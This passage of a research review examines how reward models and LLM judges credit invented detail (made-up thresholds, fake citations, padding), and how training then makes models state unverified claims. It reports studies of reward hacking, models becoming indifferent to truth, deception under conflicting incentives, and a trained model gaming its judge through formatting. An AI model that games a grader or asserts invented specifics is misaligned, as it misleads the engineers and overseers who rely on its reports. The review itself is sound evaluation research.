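Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 if the model consistently reports what it believes or consistently reports the opposite, because its claims depend on its beliefs in both cases. It is near 1 if the claims don't depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting its beliefs about the products, rather than confused about them.

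This is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce baseless assertions when the approver can't see the facts. It's weaker evidence about plans, because the reward was customer satisfaction, with no specificity requirement, and an unverified claim can be vague, as in "significant reductions in delivery time". The effect was also much smaller elsewhere. Unverified claims rose by 9.4% on a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and by 4.2% on political questions. The judge measured this category fairly well, agreeing with the majority of human raters 90% of the time on a sample of 30 scenarios, though the raters agreed only slightly with one another.

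Later work finds the same gap between judgment and statement in much stronger models, but does not trace it to preference training. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately and to have larger gaps. When Zyskind built Astra's answers from its judgments and separate checks of the papers it cited, 95% stated plainly that the question was unstudied.

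*K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real requests from scientists, found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Two models with almost the same overall quality had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. The benchmark doesn't establish which training choices explain the difference. Preference training doesn't increase every form of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant difference in faked answers between models with and without it.

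### Whether the planner has to intend it

Liang and colleagues describe models as agents with an "effective intent", meaning the outcomes a model prioritizes. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the indifference to truth comes from the reward instead, because training on human preferences gives truth no weight. That goes too far, since raters do mark down the errors they notice, but the errors they miss are enough to produce pseudo-specificity.

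Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. Biasing the coins toward trading and concealing would make this happen more often, but the program would still have no intention to deceive.

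Training on a grader's score can make a planner include invented details more often, even if it first included them by chance. Suppose 10% of a planner's plans happen to contain an invented threshold, graders give higher scores to plans with thresholds, and each update multiplies the odds of including one by 1.05. After about 90 updates, 90% of the plans will contain an invented threshold. This calculation doesn't depend on the planner's goals or its knowledge of the grader.

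Researchers disagree about what evidence would show intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) compares a model's accuracy on equally difficult questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no". It treats a systematic difference in accuracy as sufficient to infer a hidden goal, though not to confirm deception. Shkolnikov objects to such inferences because a model may favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to any gain from misleading. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that the model can give the right answer, which rules out ignorance, but still declines to interpret the model's internal signals as belief or intention.

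The ability to mislead is also different from the tendency to do so. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models advised someone whose interests differed from their own. Given a hint, the strongest could work out the strategically vague message that economic theory predicts. Without it, the models reported the true value plus their own bias, which the other party could subtract. Honesty was also more advantageous than vagueness in that setting, so the experiment can't show what the models would do where vagueness is more advantageous.

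Varying what the recipient knows is more informative. In some of Shkolnikov's experiments with two families of open models, this did change the model's preference for a deceptive answer. A developer could do the same with a planner by telling it in half the tasks that the grader has last month's latency records. A planner that invents thresholds equally often in both halves is following a habit. If it invents them only when the grader has no records, it is responding to the chance of being caught, which is closer to what people mean by intent.

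A planner might invent a threshold such as 437 ms out of general habit, or because the grader can't check it. The number is useless to the engineer in both cases, so the label applies to both. Attributing the problem to training requires comparing the planner before and after training, as Liang and colleagues did. The planner's motive, if it has one, matters more for the repair than for the label. Giving the grader latency records for some tasks might break a general habit of inventing thresholds, but a planner that responds to what the grader can check would keep inventing them on the other tasks.

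## Do graders prefer longer texts?

A grader has a length bias if it scores longer texts differently, usually higher, than shorter texts of equal quality. Plan B for the slow checkout service has 49 words and Plan A has 14, so a grader that favours longer texts would prefer Plan B however it judged the thresholds. Length bias is the best-measured form of the first premise, that graders favour the look of detail, because researchers can count words without deciding which details are useful.

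### Rewrites and regressions

The direct way to measure length bias is to make an answer longer without changing what it says and see whether its score changes. A language model usually does the rewriting. Keeping the quality equal is hard, because the longer version may explain a step more clearly or introduce a mistake. To check for this, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had computer science students compare 250 lengthened answers with the originals. Three students rated each pair on a five-point scale where 3 meant equivalent. Rewriting also gives a text the style of the model that rewrote it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore lengthen each answer, rewrite the result to undo the lengthening, and compare the two rewritten versions.

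The other method is a regression on comparisons that already exist. If $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ are their lengths in hundreds of words, a simple version is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,(L_A - L_B)$$

Here $b$ is the effect of length and $a$ is A's advantage at equal length. Suppose a chatbot's answers run 100 words longer than its rival's and win 65% of the comparisons. If $b$ is 0.4, then $a$ is 0.2, and the chatbot would win only 55% at equal length. The regression is easy to run, but it can't show why longer answers win. If one plan is longer because it includes a rollback step, some of its advantage is deserved, and $b$ includes that part too.

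### The early findings

Singhal et al. (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that answer length correlated with the preferences that developers use to train reward models. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), GPT-4 as a judge tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality, which helped wordy models in rankings by win rate. To correct for this bias, Dubois et al. (2024) introduced Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

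In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu and colleagues argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they have more information mass. They split a judge's preference into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. They measured information mass by conditional entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to encode an answer for someone who already knows the question, so predictable text has little of it. They had models write answers in assigned styles, including a verbose one "filled with trivial information" and tangential anecdotes, and a relevant one that stayed on the core of the question.

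If judges respond to information mass, they could reward an invented threshold more than a stock phrase of the same length. Entropy depends on how hard a text is to predict, and a made-up number is very hard to predict. A three-digit threshold picked at random carries almost 10 bits ($\log_2 900 \approx 9.8$), yet the 437 ms in Plan B adds no constraint. This inference goes beyond Hu and colleagues' finding, which concerns whole answers.

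### Lengthening the worse answer

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM, a framework that tests judges for twelve biases, including a preference for text with fabricated references. CALM makes one change to what the judge reads and checks whether the verdict changes.

For the verbosity test, Ye and colleagues took 500 questions from two collections of mathematics problems and one of school science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a good answer and a poorer one to each question, then lengthened the poorer one under instructions to stay within the scope of the original. Each judge compared the two answers before and after this change. The "robustness rate" is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. Verdicts also vary at random, so Ye and colleagues had the judges repeat the comparison with nothing changed.

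GPT-4o was the most stable of the six judges. It kept 99.8% of its verdicts when nothing changed and 97.7% after the lengthening, so the extra text lowered its consistency by 2.1 points. The drop was 4.7 points for Claude 3.5, between 7.5 and 9.8 for GPT-4-Turbo, GLM-4 and ChatGPT, and 11 for Qwen2.

These effects are small, but the test was easy for the judges because one answer in each pair was better by design. Length could change a verdict only if it outweighed that difference. Ye and colleagues found larger biases of other kinds on a dataset where the paired answers were closer in quality, and they suggest that closeness as a reason. They didn't run the verbosity test on that dataset. Plans that one planner samples for the same task are also often close in quality, so CALM's figures may understate how much length affects judgments between them.

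The robustness rate also doesn't show the direction of a change. When Ye and colleagues lengthened answers by different amounts, some judges increasingly preferred the longer answer, while others disfavored excessively long ones.

### Reward models that penalize length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same split among reward models. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school math problems with easily checked answers. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model scored all three, and the researchers counted how often each correct version beat the incorrect solution. Without a length bias, the concise and verbose versions would win equally often.

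They also tried a correction. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ associated with verbosity. They removed the part of each text's activations $h$ that lies along this direction and computed the score from what was left:

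$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
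| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer texts. It picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is much longer than the incorrect one, but it can't tell them apart when their lengths are similar. Correcting for length reduces its accuracy to about chance, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from length.

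The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B falls 25 points, to just above chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. The correction recovers most of the loss for three of the models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gain of 2.1 points isn't statistically significant.

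Some of that penalty may be deserved. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and "additional context" as well as more words, and a small model that triples the length of a solution could easily add a clumsy or mistaken sentence. Even so, scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one is a serious error. A developer who assumes that every grader prefers longer texts would be wrong about four of these five, which prefer shorter ones.

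### Graders that score one step at a time

Process reward models are graders that score each step of a solution separately. Researchers use them mostly in mathematics, but they are relevant here because a plan is also a list of steps, and a planner can pad any of them.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps without changing their logic, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword the steps at greater length. The longer steps consistently scored higher. Duplicated text is inert detail, so it should not have raised the scores.

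To remove the bias, Zheng and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how much of a step's score comes from its length and wordy style. They subtracted this estimate from the score, along with a small penalty for each additional token, the unit of text a model reads. The grader then chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, judging every solution by its lowest-scoring step. For solutions by Llama-3-70B, the correction cut the average length of the chosen solutions by 41% and raised accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5%. For two weaker solvers, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

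These gains are good evidence that the preference for longer steps was partly unrelated to the quality of their reasoning. If longer steps had scored higher only because they contained better reasoning, discounting length would have made the grader choose worse solutions. Without the second model, the length penalty had much less effect, shortening Llama-3-70B's chosen solutions by about 10% and leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

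### LLM judges in 2026

The largest recent measurement suggests that length bias has almost disappeared from LLM judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts have also judged, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

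*Judging the Judges* (2026) reached a different result for five of the same models. It paired answers with versions padded with filler. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
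| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The columns use different scales, so only the pattern is comparable. Llama and the two Gemini models clearly favour padding in one study but look almost neutral in the other.

The padding test seems more trustworthy on this question. MT-Bench pairs differ in many ways besides length, and the correlations reflect all of those differences. Longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation. The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103.

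The correlations may be small because of a bookkeeping error. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and Norman and colleagues define their measure by the answers in slots A and B, so the lengths must swap places along with the answers. If they don't, a judge that always picks the longer answer gets a correlation near zero, because its two verdicts on each pair cancel out. *Judging the Judges* avoids this problem by matching each verdict to the answer that was actually longer. The small correlations don't prove that Norman and colleagues made this error, but the possibility makes their result weak evidence that length bias has gone.

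The padding test used judges from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the bias in the stronger models of 2026 is an open question. Norman and colleagues also used a single rubric for comparing pairs, and a judge that is neutral under one set of instructions may not be neutral under another. A developer could measure the bias for a particular judge and rubric in an afternoon by padding a few hundred plans and scoring both versions.

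### How much of the preference is earned

A grader should often prefer the longer text. *Judging the Judges* also included pairs in which the shorter answer was the longer one with some content removed. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did so without also favouring filler, so a grader can reward completeness without rewarding length.

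Useful detail also makes plans longer. A planner can improve "Find the bottleneck" by adding which query times to compare, what result would rule out the database as the cause, and when to restore Monday's version. A grader that ignored the added words would miss the improvement.

Fein and colleagues' data show that a simple correlation between length and score can mislead. On RewardBench 2, a varied set of prompts with better and worse answers, the scores of all five reward models rose with length. The correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models, yet the newer models penalized verbose solutions in the mathematics test. A developer who looked only at the correlations would conclude that the newer models favour long answers and might add a length penalty, which would make them underrate verbose correct solutions even more.

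Part of the explanation is probably that different prompts call for answers of different lengths and quality. Fein and colleagues also generated 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts and calculated the correlation between length and score within each prompt. The absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five reward models, which means that length accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. This within-prompt figure is more relevant to training with GRPO, which compares plans for the same task. Training can still exploit an advantage that small if it appears in every batch, but the advantage would compete with everything else that affects the score.

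### Length is a poor stand-in for concreteness

Plan B could drop its filler and keep its invented numbers. "Flag endpoints above 437 ms" is about as long as "flag endpoints that seem slow", so a grader with no length bias, or one that penalizes length, might still give credit for the threshold. Pseudo-specificity therefore doesn't require a preference for long texts, and such a preference isn't enough to show that graders favour pseudo-specificity.

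Many tests of length also vary concreteness. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, "at least 30 minutes daily", and the stress hormone cortisol. A grader that prefers it may be responding to the number of words, the specifics or the technical tone. Across their tests, graders chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.

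Very few studies vary concreteness while holding length fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest, testing jargon and vagueness separately. For each feature, they used 100 questions to compare the judgments of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with the majority view of three human raters.

The jargon result supports the premise. In the study's example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which sounds more expert but is no more useful to the reader. The reward models chose the jargon more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Their training data may have encouraged this slightly, since human annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it.

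The vagueness result goes the other way, because both kinds of grader chose vague answers over specific ones more often than people did. In each pair, the specific answer made a few detailed claims and the vague one made many broad claims. For instance, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The graders showed this preference even though most of the questions were about research, where a specific answer matters most. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may have penalized broad statements less in the training data because such statements are harder to prove false.

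This is the best evidence against the first premise, at least in its general form, because these graders, using their own standards, did not reward concrete claims over vague ones. But the vague answers also covered more topics, which weakens this evidence. A grader that counts topics would choose them for their breadth, and would presumably also favor a plan that names many tools. The graders also had no specificity requirement to apply, unlike the two judges who accepted DocRefine's irrelevant thresholds as specific.

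A direct test would take a few hundred plans and vary only how concrete certain phrases are. One version would read "flag endpoints above 437 ms", another "flag endpoints that seem slow", and a third would use a threshold of the same length taken from the service's real records. The grader would score all three with and without a specificity requirement. The difference in score between the invented number and the vague phrase would measure the credit given for looking specific. Comparing the scores for the real and invented numbers would show whether the grader can distinguish them. No published study appears to have run this test on plans.

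## Why graders credit detail they have not checked

A grader can see at a glance that "flag endpoints above 437 ms" contains a threshold. To judge whether 437 ms is sensible, it would need the service's latency records and some idea of what the engineer will do with the flagged endpoints. The second premise of the argument is that graders usually credit such detail without checking it.

### The cost of checking

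Some details are much harder to check than others. A grader can confirm with a web search that Jaeger exists, but needs the shop's traffic figures to calculate whether a 12.5% sample of traces will contain enough slow requests. Only a rehearsal can show that restoring Monday's version takes four minutes. "Monitor for 36 hours" is an instruction, not a factual claim, so the grader would have to predict what the engineer would miss by stopping after 24. Most of a plan concerns actions that nobody has taken yet, so the grader has few records to consult.

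Citations are easier to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't, but checking them still takes a lot of work. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran software over 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers on machine learning and computer security. The software flagged 2,530, and a team of 16 people needed about a month to check those by hand. If they worked full time, that is roughly an hour per citation. Only 739 were invalid, so the software's flags could not replace the manual check.

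A database lookup is quicker but often inconclusive, since a real work may be missing from the database. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked up model-written citations in five databases, and the results matched human labels on just 46% of a sample. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that lawyers, clerks and judges in American courts still check cited cases largely by hand, although more than 1,000 filings are known to contain invented citations.

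Training multiplies the work of checking details. Lu and colleagues needed 91,600 runs for one pass through their data. If each run produced a plan with twenty details, there would be about 1.8 million to check, which would take a person some 30,000 hours at a minute each. Software could do the web searches at far lower cost, but it couldn't rehearse the rollbacks.

Spot checks don't help much either. If one of a plan's twenty details is wrong, a grader who checks three at random will find it 15% of the time.

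### Credit that a second reading would refuse

Graders also give undeserved credit when careful reading would be enough to check the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had seven candidate graders apply rubrics to a small model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, then compared each verdict with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows wrong verdicts as a share of all criteria judged.

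| Grader | Undeserved credit, medical | Credit wrongly refused, medical | Undeserved credit, science | Credit wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

All seven graders gave undeserved credit more often than they wrongly refused it. Most of this difference may arise because the small model's answers failed most of the criteria, which left more chances to give undeserved credit, rather than from general leniency. If the answers failed 70% of the criteria, close to what the panel found on a related set of medical questions, GPT-OSS-120B credited about 7% of the unmet criteria and refused about 11% of the met ones, which isn't lenient. Under the same assumption, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited more than half of the unmet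 criteria and refused hardly any of the met ones, so a planner trained against it would get points for half of what its plans left out.

The panel is also made of language models, so it may share errors with the graders it corrects. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. All scored around 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, scored 76.3 on the medical answers and 74.5 on the science ones. It matches the experts less well than GPT-OSS-120B does, but the gap is smaller than the comparison with the panel suggests.

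To find out how graders go wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the training grader gave credit and all three panel members refused it. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each case in one sentence, without mentioning the subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of fault were almost equally common. The invented examples below apply each one to the slow checkout.

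| Fault | Share of cases | The criterion asks for | The plan has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | A latency threshold, with its basis in the service's records | "Flag endpoints above 437 ms" |
| The grader treats something implicit as explicit | 34.6% | The result that would rule out the database as the cause | "Analyse query times to assess the database" |
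| The grader accepts a loose match | 29.4% | A comparison with query times from before Tuesday's release | "Benchmark the database against industry standards" |

The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was to give credit when an answer contained only one of two required elements, even though the grading prompt had told the models to refuse credit if any part was missing. In another 21.1%, the grader checked only that the answer was on the right topic. In 16.6%, it accepted an answer that made the right claim but left out the required reason or qualification. This last error matters most for pseudo-specificity, because a missing reason is often the only sign in the text that a threshold is ungrounded.

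GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. The errors don't seem to come from the graders being overloaded by judging a whole rubric at once. When Mahmoud and colleagues had medical criteria judged one at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

These rates show that weak graders read carelessly and that strong ones read much better, but not whether either would check where a number came from, which takes more work. If a criterion asks only for a latency threshold, "437 ms" meets it, and the panel would agree with the weakest grader that it does. A planner could therefore invent every number in its plans without raising the measured rate of undeserved credit.

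### Invented references and invented precision

A fake citation tests this more directly, because its only value is as apparent support. In CALM, Ye and colleagues took 150 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and had a language model add an invented book reference, web address or quotation to the worse one. The judges changed their verdicts more often than when they saw the same pair twice. ChatGPT kept its verdict 90.6% of the time when the pair was repeated unchanged, but 66.2% of the time when the fake reference was added, a drop of 24.4 points. The drop was 13.8 points for GPT-4o, 12.5 for Qwen2, 8.8 for GLM-4, 5.0 for Claude 3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4-Turbo. Books and quotations had more effect than web addresses.

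Like the verbosity test, this one doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that a fake citation may raise doubt rather than lend authority. A judge that had wrongly preferred the worse answer might then have switched to the better one. CALM also always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated CALM's tests in October 2026, they shuffled the order and added citations to the better answer too.

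Their main subject was typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models cost 37 times less than 2026 LLM judges but were more biased, so a developer who has to buy millions of verdicts must weigh the savings against the added bias.

When Ye and colleagues asked judges to identify biases in the judging material, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 each recognised the false authority in 84% of cases. Much of the problem in the ordinary test was therefore that nobody had asked the judges to check.

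A developer can't rely on a judge's comments to reveal what swayed it. Some of CALM's judges named the fake reference as a reason for their choice. But in *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani added other unverified labels to answers, marking them as written by an expert or by a language model, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted their verdicts towards the "expert" and "new" answers, yet almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations, which discussed the content instead.

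The evidence on invented numbers is thinner. *BiasScope* (2026) names a tendency to favour answers that appear more precise "even if the precision is incorrect". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes "concreteness" among twelve biases and defines it as a preference for specific details, numbers and complex terms. In the paper's example, the correct answer says 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the wrong one says 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90". The paper reports consistent biases across 18 judges, but that result combines all twelve biases.

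Zhou and colleagues also distinguish biased judgments from mistaken ones. A judge that rewards numbers for their own sake is biased, whereas one that can't tell a good threshold from a bad one is ignorant. Ignorance alone is enough for the second premise, because a grader without the records has to give an invented threshold of 437 ms the same credit as one that an engineer took from the records. A plan with the invented number outscores a plan with no number only if the grader also rewards numbers, either out of bias or to follow a specificity requirement.

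Naboulsi's experiments show that asking models for detail they may not have can lead them to invent it. Open models that had been through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, answered 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. With no special instruction, about 34% of their answers contained a fabricated citation. Requesting a long, thorough answer raised the share to about 45%, and requesting at least two citations raised it to 74%. The request for citations works much like a specificity requirement.

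Naboulsi then built a deliberately naive grader, a simple statistical model based on surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It ranked a post-trained model's answer above the corresponding raw model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because the trained models cited more. This shows what a grader would reward if it counted sources without checking them, but it doesn't show that the reward models used in practice behave this way. Most of the rise in fabrication also appeared after training on example answers, before any preference training. Naboulsi's conclusion on whether the reward produces fake citations is "possibly, but not proven".

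### A judge that had the right answer

The effort of checking can't explain every lapse. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a judge that was given the correct answer to every question and still accepted wrong answers. Su trained four language models under four reward mixtures, for 16 runs in all. In one run, a small Qwen3 model's reward came entirely from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answers to factual questions with reference answers.

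On 150 questions from a separate collection, GPT-4o passed 5.3% of this model's answers before training and 31.3% after. The share containing the reference answer or its main words went from 8.0% to 6.7%. Matching words is a crude test, since a correct answer can be phrased differently, but if correct answers had increased sixfold, the matches would probably have increased too. The judge's pass rate was also stable, averaging 33.1% over five repeats with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

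The presentation had changed. The trained model's answers had headings, bullet points and bold type. On the questions it was trained for, 55% of its answers included an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. These sections closely resemble pseudo-specific detail because they look like the background an expert would give but do nothing to make the answer correct.

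To test the effect of format alone, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure the original model's answers without changing their content, and the pass rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The rise may not come from format alone, because GPT-4o knows many of the answers and may have corrected some while reformatting, and Su didn't repeat the word match afterwards. The trained model's own answers also gained ten points when GPT-4o reformatted them, but lost about one when GPT-5 did. The gain with GPT-4o doesn't fit Su's explanation that the trained model had already settled on the style the judge scored highest.

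Su later replaced the long grading prompt, full of examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem did not recur in many further runs. It had appeared in only one of the first 16, so its absence is encouraging but doesn't prove that the short prompt fixed it. The problem arose even though GPT-4o only had to compare an answer with one line of text. Graders of plans seldom have even that line, so the case is a warning for plan grading.

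### What detail does to human graders

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they can inherit people's mistakes about detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about events in the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, yet the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

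Plans gain plausibility in the same way. "The payment provider changed its timeout on Tuesday, and this is slowing the checkout" sounds more convincing than "the payment provider is slowing the checkout", although it has an extra way to be wrong. These extra ways add up. An instruction isn't true or false, but it usually rests on an assumption, for instance that Monday's version is still available to restore. If a plan rests on $n$ independent assumptions and each holds with probability $p$, they all hold with probability $p^n$. For twenty assumptions that are each 95% likely,

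$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A grader who reads the plan line by line will find every line believable, but the plan as written will still fail somewhere nearly two times in three. If the plan had only five assumptions, all of them would hold 77% of the time.

The calculation can be too pessimistic. If all twenty assumptions come from one document, they may be true or false together, and the probability that they all hold could be close to 95%. An engineer can often work around a false assumption, and a false detail that rules nothing out does no harm. Her chance of fixing the checkout is therefore higher than 0.36, which is the chance that she can follow the plan without changing anything.

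Irrelevant detail also affects how much people trust a source. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, Bell and Loftus (1989) gave mock jurors summaries of a robbery and murder trial and varied how much trivial detail the eyewitnesses remembered. Detailed testimony influenced the verdicts even when the detail had nothing to do with the culprit. The jurors had some reason for this, since a witness who noticed small things may well have been paying attention to the large ones. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) similarly found that people took a precise estimate as a sign that its author was confident. This is a fair guide among people, because someone who is guessing tends to round. But a language model can write "437" as easily as "about 400", so readers can infer much less about what the model knows from an exact figure.

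People also value precision in its own right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked which of two estimates people preferred after showing them the true value. In one question, the American government had spent $22.5 billion on education. Most people preferred the estimate "$18 to $20 billion" to "$20 to $40 billion", although only the second contains the truth. Yaniv and Foster described such preferences with a trade-off between error and width, where a lower score is better:

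$$\frac{|t - m|}{g} + \alpha \ln g$$

Here $t$ is the true value, $m$ the middle of the estimate, $g$ its width, and $\alpha$ the weight a person gives to being informative. With $\alpha = 1$, the narrow estimate scores 1.75 + 0.69 = 2.44 and the wide one 0.38 + 3.00 = 3.37. The lower score is better, so the narrow estimate wins. This preference is sensible, because $20 billion is close to the truth and "$20 to $40 billion" is of little use.

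The formula also suggests how grading goes wrong. A grader who doesn't know $t$ can't calculate the first term, so they can judge estimates only by width and will always prefer the narrower one. Yaniv and Foster's participants could weigh precision against error because they had been told the answer.

One clue that lie detection researchers use is how easily a statement's details can be checked. Liars give details to seem credible, but they also fear investigation. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, proposed that liars therefore prefer details that an investigator can't check. A truthful person is more likely to mention a named companion, a card payment or a place with cameras. Two meta-analyses from 2021, one by Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer and one by Palena, Caso, Vrij and Nahari, support the idea but find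 a modest effect of roughly half a standard deviation or less. At half a standard deviation, a random true statement contains more checkable details than a random false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The clue is probably weaker still for planners, which are under no pressure to avoid checkable details unless training has penalised them for details that failed a check.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that people check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The sample includes only fabrications that reviewers missed, so it can't show how many they caught in papers they rejected. But the misses are unsurprising, since 76.7% of reviewers in the survey by Xu and colleagues did not check references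 thoroughly. Reviewers have limited time, and most reasonably spend it on the argument.

### Where checking works

Graders can catch some bad detail without looking it up. With no tools or references, GPT-OSS-120B gave about an eighth as much undeserved credit as Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same medical answers, just by reading them better. Some fabricated references can also be spotted from their wording. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a small classifier on only the text of references. When given a real and a fabricated reference, the classifier rated the fabricated one as more suspicious 88% of the time, and 83% of the time when the references came from language models it had not been trained on.

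Judges can do well on harder questions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 legal citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% named a law that doesn't exist, while 45.2% named a real one that didn't support the claim, so a search for invented laws would have missed nearly all the bad citations. An LLM judge checking for both kinds of error agreed with a team of three legal reviewers on 91% of the answers that cited a law. In every disagreement, the judge had missed a bad citation that the team caught.

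The two judges who gave DocRefine no credit for its HDBSCAN clustering showed the same ability when grading a plan. Strong graders can evidently catch contradictions and unsuitable tools in a plan, because doing so requires only the text and general technical knowledge. Checking a latency threshold also requires records, which a developer can supply, but someone still has to rehearse the rollback to check that it works.

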